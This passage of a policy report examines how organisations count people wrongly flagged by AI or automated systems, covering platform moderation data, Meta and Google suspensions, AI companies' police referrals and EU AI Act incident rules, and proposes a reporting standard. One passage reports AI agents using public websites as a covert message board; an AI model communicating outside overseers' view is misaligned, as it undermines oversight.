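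| Platform | Measures in the database (millions) | Measures in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The platforms' reports and their database entries should roughly agree. They do for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, but YouTube's report contains about 175 times as many measures as its database entries. X has submitted statements only about illegal content since the database began, so someone relying on the database would conclude that X never restricts anyone for breaking its own rules.

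Some of the differences may come from classification. Snapchat recorded 1.76 million actions taken after users' notices in the database, but only 2,961 in its report. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case in which Snapchat seems to have confused the EU's trusted flaggers with an internal programme of the same name. Snapchat could also be using "notice" to mean different things in the database and the report.

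The records of human involvement are even less reliable. TikTok labelled 91% of its statements fully automated, which is consistent with its report. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't label a single statement fully automated. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions as partly automated, with no automated detection, but reported very high levels of solely automated measures. X marked practically everything as manual, but Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because nearly all the decisions came on the day the content was posted.

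TikTok and X also entered their decisions in the database late, after a median of 17.6 and 30.9 days respectively, compared with a day or less for LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier research that found similar problems, with platforms formally complying but omitting many optional details and contradicting their own reports.

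The common format made it possible to find these contradictions by computer, so the reform has already been useful. But until platforms resolve them, the database is not a reliable basis for ranking platforms by how often they restrict people or involve a human.

### Disputes outside the platform

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. According to Pingen, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, compared with 165 million internal complaints.

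One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025. However, Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that this figure includes cases in which the platform didn't send the content and the user won by default. A default decision doesn't show that the restriction was wrong.

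The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of cases, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. An auditor should count default decisions separately and calculate the overturn rate only from cases where someone saw the content. Even that rate will cover only people persistent enough to take their complaint outside the platform.

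### The Meta suspensions of 2025

In 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users said Meta had wrongly suspended them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. CTV News reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC. One was Yassmine Boussihmed, a Dutch woman who in April lost her dress shop's account, which had over 5,000 followers.

Meta treats the first suspension as provisional. It restores the account if the user wins an appeal and bans her permanently if she loses, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. But Meta has reversed some decisions even after rejecting an appeal. It disabled the accounts of David, a user from Aberdeen, on 4 June 2025 and rejected his appeal. Journalists raised his case on 3 July, 29 days after he was locked out, and Arise TV reports that Meta restored his account within hours and apologised.

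If the appeal figures include David, they show that Meta rejected his appeal and upheld his suspension. Meta later restored his account through the press office, and the figures may have no category for that. He also lives outside the EU, so the DSA's records don't cover him.

Human review did not prevent these mistakes. A human moderator apparently double-checked and confirmed one man's ban in June, according to Slashdot, a news aggregator that quotes the BBC. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, the company banned him again on Instagram and, for the first time, on Facebook. Two days later he had Facebook back but not Instagram. A yearly count of his final status would miss most of these bans and reversals.

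Nobody outside Meta knows how many people the company suspended by mistake. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* mentions a petition with over 36,000 signatures, but people who were not suspended can sign a petition too. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, refers to thousands of accounts. The entry's summary is AI-generated from press coverage, so its figure is not an independent count.

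Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one, and said it used both AI and people to enforce its rules. In July it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. Many of those removals may well have protected children. To judge the complaints, an outsider would need to know how many accounts Meta suspended under these rules and later restored by any route, how long each was locked, and whether a person reviewed the case first.

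A similar dispute followed in May 2026, when Meta's systems for checking ages and detecting fake accounts suspended legitimate users, particularly in Taiwan, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026).

### The father whose photographs Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press calls Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals because a doctor needed to see an infection. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the child recovered. Gizmodo writes that Google disabled Mark's account for "harmful content" two days after he took the pictures.

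Software flagged a photograph, and Google employees then looked through a man's family pictures, according to EFF. They also flagged a video. Google reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, which passed the case to the police. He appealed to Google within days and lost.

He learned about the police investigation only in December, when a letter arrived with copies of the search warrants. Slashdot, quoting the New York Times, reports that the search took place within a week of the photographs and that investigators had asked for his messages, location history, internet searches and every stored file. The investigators concluded that no crime had occurred. Houston police cleared another father in a similar case.

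| Organisation | What its own records would show |
|---|---|
| Google | A report to NCMEC, a disabled account and a failed appeal |
| NCMEC | A report passed to the police |
| San Francisco police | A search and an investigation that found no crime |

Counting failed appeals would make this case look like a correct flag, and counting arrests would leave it out. Google knew about the warrants because the police had served one on the company, but it didn't learn what the police had found until Mark brought it their documents. It still refused to restore the account. Google may apply broader rules than the criminal law, so it didn't have to agree with the police. But if it had recorded police findings alongside suspensions, it could at least have counted how often the two disagreed.

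The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* lists what Mark lost, including his emails, contacts, phone plan and photographs of his son's first years. The headline describes a ten-month investigation, whereas EFF says the police cleared both fathers quickly. Both accounts could fit the same dates, because Mark did not hear from the police for ten months and the investigation itself may have ended much sooner.

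Google later published *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, which gives totals of over one million reports to NCMEC and about 270,000 account suspensions in half a year. The post attributes an "incredibly low false positive rate" to comparing uploads with confirmed abuse images. That may be true of such comparisons, but the claim doesn't cover flags like Mark's, because a new family photograph isn't in any collection of confirmed images.

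Matches with known images can also implicate the wrong person. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes Mark Russo, who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months. Google had apparently flagged the file correctly, but it couldn't tell from the match why he had it.

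### Chats that AI companies refer to the police

AI companies now make similar referrals. At OpenAI, software looks for users who may be planning to hurt someone, and people review the chats and can contact the police in serious cases. The company made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't break down this figure, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gives no baseline.

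Some referrals are clearly worth making. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story, reports that a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in May the local sheriff's office received two months of his messages. The woman told police he had been harassing her since the breakup. Police arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

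That case became public because it reached a court, which would not happen if police visited someone, found that they were writing a crime novel, and left. OpenAI has not published how many of its 200 referrals ended that way, led to a search or an arrest, or were ignored by police. The company may not know, since police have no obvious reason to report back. It could still publish how many referrals have no outcome on record, and how many chats its staff reviewed but decided not to refer, so that readers could compare the 200 referrals with the total reviewed.

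The transfer can also leave out context. In the Florida case, the file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The officer who read it saw repeated planning, and the later guilty plea supports that reading. With a more ambiguous conversation, police might need the replies to tell a threat from a story the chatbot had helped write.

Anthropic's referrals are harder to count. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant's blog post, found two referrals within six weeks and no published threshold for either. Employees made the decision to refer, and the model did not contact the police itself. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) uses police records to count at least nine reports this year of threats against the company's staff and offices. Five of the threats were made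 in conversations with its chatbot, and Anthropic gave police information identifying the users, even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

A company may reasonably prefer to let the police judge a doubtful threat against its employees. But it should record its staff's doubts, because the total number of referrals doesn't show which reports the company believed and which it considered weak.

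OpenAI is also adding restrictions that stop short of a referral. ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and it may end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence. The company is working on applying the stricter limits to anyone its software predicts is under 18, even without any sign of violent intent. An adult whom the software takes for a teenager might get a vaguer answer and never know why, much like the author of a demoted post. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027, which could include how often each restriction was applied and how many of the affected users turned out to be adults.

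## What existing incident-reporting rules count

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to record every demotion, but most of the figures in the other cases came from voluntary publication, auditors, courts or journalists. Several laws and public schemes now set out which AI incidents organisations should report. Three examples show how much these rules would catch: a five-minute police stop after a false match, a six-week suspension of a benefit, and several thousand payments that each arrive a day late. In all three, the organisation eventually clears the people affected.

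### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. The high-risk uses in its Annex III include deciding eligibility for public benefits, several kinds of police work and recognising faces at a distance. Content moderation is not on the list. A simple comparison of names and dates may not count as AI under the Act, so a scheme like HMRC's could fall outside it however much harm it did.

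For high-risk systems, the duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full. An incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
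- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody has to report an incident that is less than serious, and the Act doesn't define "incident" on its own.

The main duty to report falls on the provider, the company or public body that supplies the system under its own name. It must report to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, in the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, gives the reporting deadlines.

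| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
| A person has died | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days |

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a benefits agency. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The draft guidance gives it 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

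This arrangement depends heavily on the deployer's records. A software company knows that its model flagged a claim, but only the agency knows that it stopped the payment and later found nothing wrong. The agency has to report this only if it has recognised a serious incident, and an agency that doesn't count cleared cases is unlikely to recognise one. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to publish the reports that are filed.

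### When the duty starts

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that opened the consultation. After the Act was amended in July 2026, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, still described the final version as unpublished, so an auditor should check for a newer text before relying on the draft's wording.

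The start date is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended *Article 113*. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

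But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part, along with the deployer's duty to tell the provider. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), a training company's blog post, concludes that reporting for high-risk systems is not yet in force. Most organisations will probably read the law this way, since it's hard to enforce a duty on a category that doesn't legally exist yet, but the amended text doesn't settle the matter.

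The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act confirm that a model on the market before a cut-off date stays exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 as the end of this exemption for systems meant for public authorities. A benefits agency could therefore run an old fraud model for almost four more years before the Act required it to report anything.

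### Whether a mistaken intervention infringes a right

Parts of the draft guidance favor people who have been flagged. It lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, and it covers harm that a system causes through a human decision. In one example, credit-scoring software wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender therefore refuses them a loan. An agency could not avoid the reporting duty just by pointing out that a caseworker made the final choice.

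A provider might avoid having to report the incident by blaming the caseworker's mistake. The draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". The principal at Kenwood High School overlooked a cancelled alert, and the officers who detained Shaun Thompson doubted that he was the man on their watchlist. If similar events happened in the EU, a provider could argue that the users had caused the harm.

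The part of the definition about fundamental rights is the bigger obstacle. The Commission wants to read it narrowly because Article 73 covers only serious incidents, although this part doesn't contain the word "serious". Under the draft, an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The examples are recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

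There must also be an infringement, and not every mistake is one. The Charter permits limits on most rights if the limits are proportionate and have a basis in law. Police who have good grounds for stopping someone can act lawfully even if they have the wrong person. The obligation infringed must also come from EU law. Rules on data protection and discrimination would often qualify, but a purely national rule about how to check benefit claims might not.

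This makes the five-minute stop very unlikely to be reportable on its own. A stop that followed an unlawful use of the cameras might be an exception, because the Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places. Otherwise, stops are most likely to be reportable as a pattern across ethnic groups, but the draft doesn't explain what "frequently" means. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2024–25 report were for Black people. Those eight were 80% of false alerts, 0.39% of all alerts and 0.00025% of faces scanned. If London were in the EU, the provider could choose the share of faces scanned and conclude that it had nothing to report.

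The six-week suspension is harder to classify. Treating the money as property helps only a little, because the draft's tests suit damaged objects better than late payments. They include whether the owner can still use the property and whether the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price, but also the effect on someone's livelihood, how permanent the damage is and whether it leads to further harm. A claimant who borrowed money for rent and later received the missed payments would probably fall below the threshold, while one who was evicted might not. A psychological illness that stopped her functioning day to day could count as serious harm to health. The agency would have to ask the claimant what happened during the six weeks to know which of these applied.

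One suspension does not meet the large-scale test for an infringement of rights. Suspending payments to thousands of entitled families would meet it, but somebody would still have to decide that the suspensions were unlawful, for instance because stopping the money before writing to anyone was disproportionate. The 15-day deadline will usually expire long before a court rules on that, so the provider has to judge whether its own customer broke the law, and filing the report could look like an admission. An agency that believes its procedure is lawful would see no reason to report even a very large number of wrongful suspensions.

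The one-day delays affect enough people to meet the test, but each interference is too small. A footnote in the draft suggests that the scale and scope of harm should generally affect how serious it is, which leaves some room for adding up small harms, but the main text requires both scale and significance. An authority could also follow the Court of Appeal's reasoning in the South Wales facial recognition case that an effect on one person doesn't carry more weight because others share it.

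Unequal delays are more likely to be reportable. The DWP's model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. If a benefits agency in the EU referred citizens of other member states at a similarly higher rate and could not justify it, the disparity might amount to indirect discrimination, which EU law prohibits. The agency would discover the disparity only if it compared referrals between the groups, because comparing refusals alone could make the model look fair.

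Lawyers disagree about the threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* reads the draft as excluding isolated or minor rights violations, while Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* treats the examples of indirect harm, such as the refused loan, as a sign of broad scope. The draft supports both readings, because it uses the loan example to illustrate causation and introduces the large-scale test later. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry had already criticised many terms in the definition as vague. Under the current draft, none of the three examples would reliably lead to a report.

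### The OECD's definitions and its monitor

Perset and Aranda set out the OECD's definitions, which have a lower threshold and a separate category for serious incidents. The housing-benefit claimant's seven weeks would count as an incident, and so might a short stop that left someone badly shaken. A match that the caseworker dropped before anyone suspended the payments would count only as a hazard.

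These definitions create no duty to report. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a list of 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can collect comparable information. The criteria include the type and severity of the harm and who suffered it. A government that adopted the framework would still have to decide which events organisations must report.

The OECD also runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news articles. *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands*, its entry on the Child Benefit suspensions, labels them an AI incident with economic harm to consumers and children. The monitor counted the harm as real even though HMRC restored payments to most of these families. It therefore treated the suspensions, an interim measure, as an endpoint, which the AI Act might not do.

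The entry's details are less reliable. It attributes the harm directly to an AI system's malfunction, but HMRC's software compared records without a trained model, and staff suspended the payments under a policy managers had chosen. Two of the headlines it lists mention 35,000 families, whereas the National Audit Office counted 23,794 people with suspended payments. The classification is AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns readers not to present it as the OECD's official view.

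All the articles in the entry date from 26 to 28 October 2025. HMRC had suspended payments to 1,411 entitled claimants in its pilot the year before. A monitor that depends on the press can record a programme only after reporters cover it, and it counts thousands of families as one incident, so the number of entries does not show how many people were affected.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has the same limits. It covers any alleged "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A five-minute police stop would qualify, as would a wrong flag that a caseworker caught just in time. But people submit incidents by pointing editors to a published report, and several reports about one event go into a single entry. Someone whom police stop and release will appear there only if she tells her story publicly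 and someone submits it. Like the lists of wrongful arrests in the United States, the database can supply examples but no error rate.

### Transparency records in the UK

Since 2024, the UK government has required central departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public, under a standard it introduced in 2021. Some other public bodies that deliver services must also comply, but police forces and local councils can choose whether to.

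A record describes what a tool is for, what data it uses, how staff act on its output and how people can appeal. It is useful before an audit because it shows where in the process an intervention might happen. It doesn't have to include how many people the tool flagged or what happened to them. It has a field for the frequency and scale of use, but a department can claim an exemption from filling it in, as the DWP did for its advances model.

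A department could therefore complete a record in full without publishing anything about people it had flagged and then cleared. The standard also covers only certain tools, so an agency's other automated checks may have no record. HMRC's simple matching of travel data would be a borderline case.

### American rules that reach suspensions and stops

The United States has no general duty to report AI incidents, but two older laws deal with interim measures more directly than most newer AI rules do.

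The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many federal benefit programmes in which agencies compare databases. Before an agency suspends, reduces or ends someone's payments because of a match, it must generally verify the information independently and tell the person what it has found. It must then give the person 30 days to contest the finding, unless another rule sets a different period. An agency can act sooner if public health or safety is at risk, and Congress has exempted some kinds of matching.

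HMRC could not have suspended payments as it did in 2025 under a rule like this, but the law's reporting would still have missed some harms. Each agency has a board that approves its matching programmes and reports on them every year, including any breaches of the agreements that govern them. No agreement is breached when a claimant gets a notice and spends three weeks proving that the match was wrong, so the report leaves out her case.

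California's Racial and Identity Profiling Act of 2015 comes closest to counting the five-minute stop. Police must file a report whenever they detain someone, even if they take no further action. The report gives the reason for the stop, its length in minutes, what officers did, how it ended and the person's race as the officer perceived it. Gaebler and Goel analysed data on 2.8 million stops reported under this law. The law is less useful for auditing AI flags because the standard reasons for a stop don't single out AI alerts, and officers need not report a conversation that the person is free to walk away from.

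Rules written specifically for AI do less. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including monitoring for adverse effects and a way to appeal. The agencies don't have to publish how many people they flag and then clear. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. An ordinary stop or suspension would not meet that definition.

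### Reports of near misses in aviation and medicine

Aviation began collecting reports of events less serious than accidents after a disaster that an earlier warning might have prevented. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died.

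The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection and analysis of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The FAA will usually waive the penalty if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

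Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send in around 100,000 reports a year. Medicine has tried a similar approach. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send confidential reports to outside patient safety organisations and largely keeps those reports out of lawsuits. The National Health Service in England began collecting reports of incidents nationally in 2003, including incidents that harmed nobody. By the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year, and roughly 70% of them described no harm.

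A caseworker who suspected that a model kept wrongly matching people with common surnames might welcome somewhere to report it other than her manager. An outside analyst could also spot the same fault in several agencies. But pilots have a stronger reason to report problems, because they may die in the next crash, while a caseworker loses nothing when another claimant goes without rent money. The system would also need to accept reports from claimants. Those reports could not replace the ordinary case file, because a claimant seeking back payments needs a record with her name on it.

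Voluntary reports don't measure how often a problem occurs. NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports on a problem gives, at best, a minimum. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (2007), by Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, compared incident reports with patients' notes at one English hospital. The notes for 1,006 admissions showed 110 in which an incident had harmed the patient, and the hospital's reporting system had picked up six of those.

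A rise in reports can be a good sign if it means that staff have become more willing to speak up. An agency that set targets for fewer reports would probably get fewer, even if nothing changed for claimants. A benefits agency can count suspensions without voluntary reports, since its payment system should already have a record of each one. Voluntary reports would be more useful for explaining why a suspension happened, or for finding interventions that are missing from the data, such as an unrecorded conversation in the street.

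### The case for a high threshold

The Commission defends its narrow reading by arguing that, without a filter, authorities would receive a flow of reports that don't require any action. This is a reasonable worry. After the EU's new data protection rules took effect in 2018, the UK regulator was getting about 500 calls a week about data breaches, and in roughly a third of them the caller decided after a discussion that the breach didn't need reporting. Reports of two million hospital incidents a year are also far more than any national team can read closely. A regulator with a backlog of reports about one-day payment delays might be slow to open a report of a death.

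Thresholds can also exclude events that are worth knowing about even though they have not yet seriously harmed anyone. In an example that did not involve flags, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had used public websites, including a dormant German wiki, as a message board. Hennis finds that the event fell below the AI Act's threshold because it led to none of the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI said that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

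The overload argument applies much less to totals than to individual reports, each of which someone has to open and assess. An agency that suspended 2,000 payments and cleared 1,700 of the claimants could report both numbers in one line of a table, without giving the authority any extra cases to investigate.

EU law requires medical device manufacturers to report serious incidents one by one, and also to report a statistically significant increase in less serious ones if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Applying the second requirement to AI flags would help to catch a model that got worse after an update. It would be less useful against a programme that had wrongly suspended many people from its first week, because the number of wrongful suspensions might never rise, so a regulator would also need to know the starting number.

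The AI Act has no matching rule, but its Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. A July 2026 EU regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include fields for the number of people flagged, restricted and cleared, and for how long each restriction lasted. Providers would have to get those figures from the agencies and police forces that use their systems, and many of these users don't yet collect them.

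## A proposed standard for reporting AI-flagged interventions

Under most current rules, an organisation can restrict someone because of an AI flag, later clear them and never report the case. This section proposes a new standard for counting such cases. No regulator has adopted it, and its suggested numbers are judgements that users should adjust, but nearly every element has a precedent in fields such as policing, banking or medicine.

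The standard can build on two recent templates for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory, including severity and type of harm. The number of people affected is optional, and no field records how long the harm lasted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form that links first, follow-up and final reports and lets the reporter mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. But the form's end date is the day the system returned to normal functioning. If a model works as designed but the agency withholds money from people entitled to it, that date does not show when they were paid.

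Both templates describe one incident at a time. The proposed standard adds a regular table of counts, which takes seven steps to produce.

### Step 1: start the record at the flag

The software should create a record with a unique case number as soon as it raises a flag. If the record begins with the intervention, nobody can tell how many flags staff dropped. The case number should appear on every later document, including those that other organisations create. Chicago's event numbers for gunshot alerts are the precedent, but here software should copy the number automatically. When a platform refers a user to the police, the police should send back the outcome under the same number.

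Each person needs a separate record. CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a study by a research institute at the City University of New York, reviewed body-camera recordings from 2022. Even in encounters that officers had recorded as stops, they filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped.

This standard would create more data about innocent people, and a list of everyone a model has ever flagged could leak or become a reason to suspect them again. The organisation should store names separately from case records and delete the link between them once the time for appeals and audits has passed, perhaps after two years. It should also bar staff from using a cleared flag as evidence against someone, and bar developers from using it to raise that person's later scores. The organisation only needs to record the total number of people who were scanned but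 not flagged.

A report of a street encounter may not need the person's name. For low-level encounters, New York police record the location, the reason and the person's race and age, which is enough to count them. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data makes an incident harder to trace, but that is a reasonable trade-off for a two-minute conversation.

### Step 2: log each event and keep every reversal

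Each change in a case, including a reversal, should add a dated row instead of overwriting the last one. The row should identify the person or software responsible. Sidhu and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which make any unauthorised change detectable. When the organisation corrects a published figure, it should keep the old version public, as the EU's template for platform reports requires.

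The main objection is that recording takes too much work. A benefits system can log most events automatically, but police officers have to enter stops by hand. New York tested this objection with the How Many Stops Act, which since July 2024 has required officers to report even encounters in which the person is free to leave. The city council passed the law over the mayor's veto. In citymeetings.nyc's *Implementation of the How Many Stops Act* (2024), a summary of a council hearing, a deputy police commissioner says that the department had opposed recording the lowest level of encounter. The department still created the forms and training, and published the first quarter's data on time.

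According to the Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*, officers filed 2.7 million reports in the first year, and each takes about 30 seconds. That is 22,500 hours, or a year's work for about a dozen officers. The 30-second estimate comes from a sponsor of the law, so it may be optimistic. At two minutes each, the reports would be a year's work for about 50 officers. The reports let the public see all the encounters that officers reported, whereas the earlier data had covered about 1% of them.

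### Step 3: publish a count for every step

The organisation should publish how many people it scored, flagged, contacted, restricted, cleared and ruled against, how many decisions it reversed, and how many cases are still open. Each count after the first should appear as a share of people scored and as a share of flags. Medicine's CONSORT flow diagram is the precedent. The figures should follow all the flags raised in a period until the cases close, and "people scored" should count each person once, however often the software checks them.

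Agencies may worry that publishing these figures would tip off fraudsters. As with the DWP's model, the share of flags that end in clearance is of little use to a fraudster. The share of claims flagged is more sensitive, since someone who learns that it is 0.1% may decide that cheating is safe. An agency with a good reason to withhold that rate could give it to the auditor, state publicly that it has done so, and still publish all the per-flag figures. It should never have to publish the model's inputs or thresholds.

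### Step 4: measure time until the restriction really ends

The reported duration should run from when the restriction begins until the person gets back what they lost, such as the money or the account. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which covers computer failures at financial firms, is a close precedent from banking. If a failure delays a service, the firm must count the downtime until it has fully provided that service.

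The report should give the median, the 90th percentile and the longest time, since a median alone, like the one the DWP published, can hide long waits. All three figures should include open cases. If four out of ten holds are still in place after 30 days, the 90th percentile is "more than 30 days" and the longest is "at least 30 days". When cases start on different dates, the survival curves described earlier give the percentiles.

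### Step 5: record the burden

Two people restricted for the same length of time can have very different experiences, so the record should include the number of contacts, the documents demanded, any search, any use of force and the amount of money withheld. California's stop reports already cover searches and force. These fields would also help a benefits agency meet the National Audit Office's recommendation on metrics.

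Staff should record what happened even if the encounter was officially minor. The Legal Defense Fund reports that New York officers used force in 1.6% of all encounters they recorded, or about 43,000 times in a year, including in some low-level ones. Searches should count even if the person agreed. According to a letter accompanying *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt and Camp, 2026), a study of body-camera footage, officers seeking consent often used ambiguous phrases such as "do you mind". Someone who hears that from an armed officer may not realise they can refuse.

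When the organisation clears someone, it should also ask them whether the restriction caused any other loss, such as a missed rent payment. Answering should be optional, and the report should show how many people did not answer instead of counting them as unharmed.

### Step 6: compare groups without misleading or exposing anyone

Reports should break down cleared cases by group, both per person scored and per flag, and show how severe the interventions were for each group. New York's police department publishes race and reason separately in its public data on low-level encounters, so the data can't be used to compare the reasons for approaching people of different races.

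Small numbers cause problems for both privacy and statistics. To protect privacy, the public report could withhold any count below ten. It would also have to withhold a second figure if readers could otherwise work out the missing count by subtraction. The auditor should still see both figures.

Small groups create a statistical problem that is harder to solve. In the CUNY ISLG study, retired judges reviewed stops that officers had initiated themselves. They found 48% of the stops of Black people unconstitutional, against 15% for people who were neither Black nor Hispanic. But only 3% of these stops were of people in the second group, and the study's statistical comparison was inconclusive. An organisation in this position should publish the margin of error, combine several years of data and avoid describing an inconclusive result as evidence of equal treatment.

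### Step 7: include a comparison group

Where it can, an organisation should check a random sample of unflagged cases, as the DWP does for its advances model. To avoid burdening more innocent people, staff should use existing records, without contacting anyone or stopping payments. Police shouldn't stop random pedestrians to create a control group, but they can compare stops after an alert with stops that began in other ways.

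An agency can also test whether it needs the interim measure. Suppose the invented benefits agency keeps paying a random 1,000 of its 2,000 flagged claims while caseworkers take 12 days to check each one. On average, 850 of these claims will be cleared, and those claimants will avoid 10,200 days without payment in total. Another 135 claims will be ineligible. If each claim is worth £20 a day, the agency will pay £32,400 on these that it would otherwise have held back, though it may recover some of it. A manager could then weigh the days without payment against the money lost to decide whether to keep the holds.

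### A severity ladder

An organisation also needs to decide which events to report individually. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that two major public incident databases have no field for severity. The OECD's scale, which runs from hazard to disaster, is too coarse to distinguish a late payment from a lost home.

New York's courts provide a better model for the lower levels. They divide police encounters into requests for information, accusatory questioning, detention, and arrest or summons, and require stronger grounds at each successive level. Like the levels of the proposed ladder, these categories depend on what officers do to someone, not on whether that person turns out to be guilty.

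| Level | Welfare | Policing | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Unseen check: no effect on the person | A caseworker checks a match and drops it | An officer looks at an alert and approaches nobody | A moderator reviews a post, which stays up |
| 1. Contact, or a delay of up to a day | A letter asks for a payslip while payments continue | An officer asks a question and the person is free to leave | A post waits two hours for review |
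| 2. Restriction of up to a week, or detention of up to ten minutes | A payment arrives four days late | Officers hold someone for five minutes to check their name | A user can't comment for three days |
| 3. Restriction of up to eight weeks, a search, or longer detention | Payments stop for six weeks | Officers detain someone for half an hour | A shop loses its account for a month |
| 4. Longer restriction, force, arrest or criminal investigation | An entitled claimant gets her benefit back after three months | Officers handcuff someone at gunpoint | A platform reports an innocent father, and police search his files |
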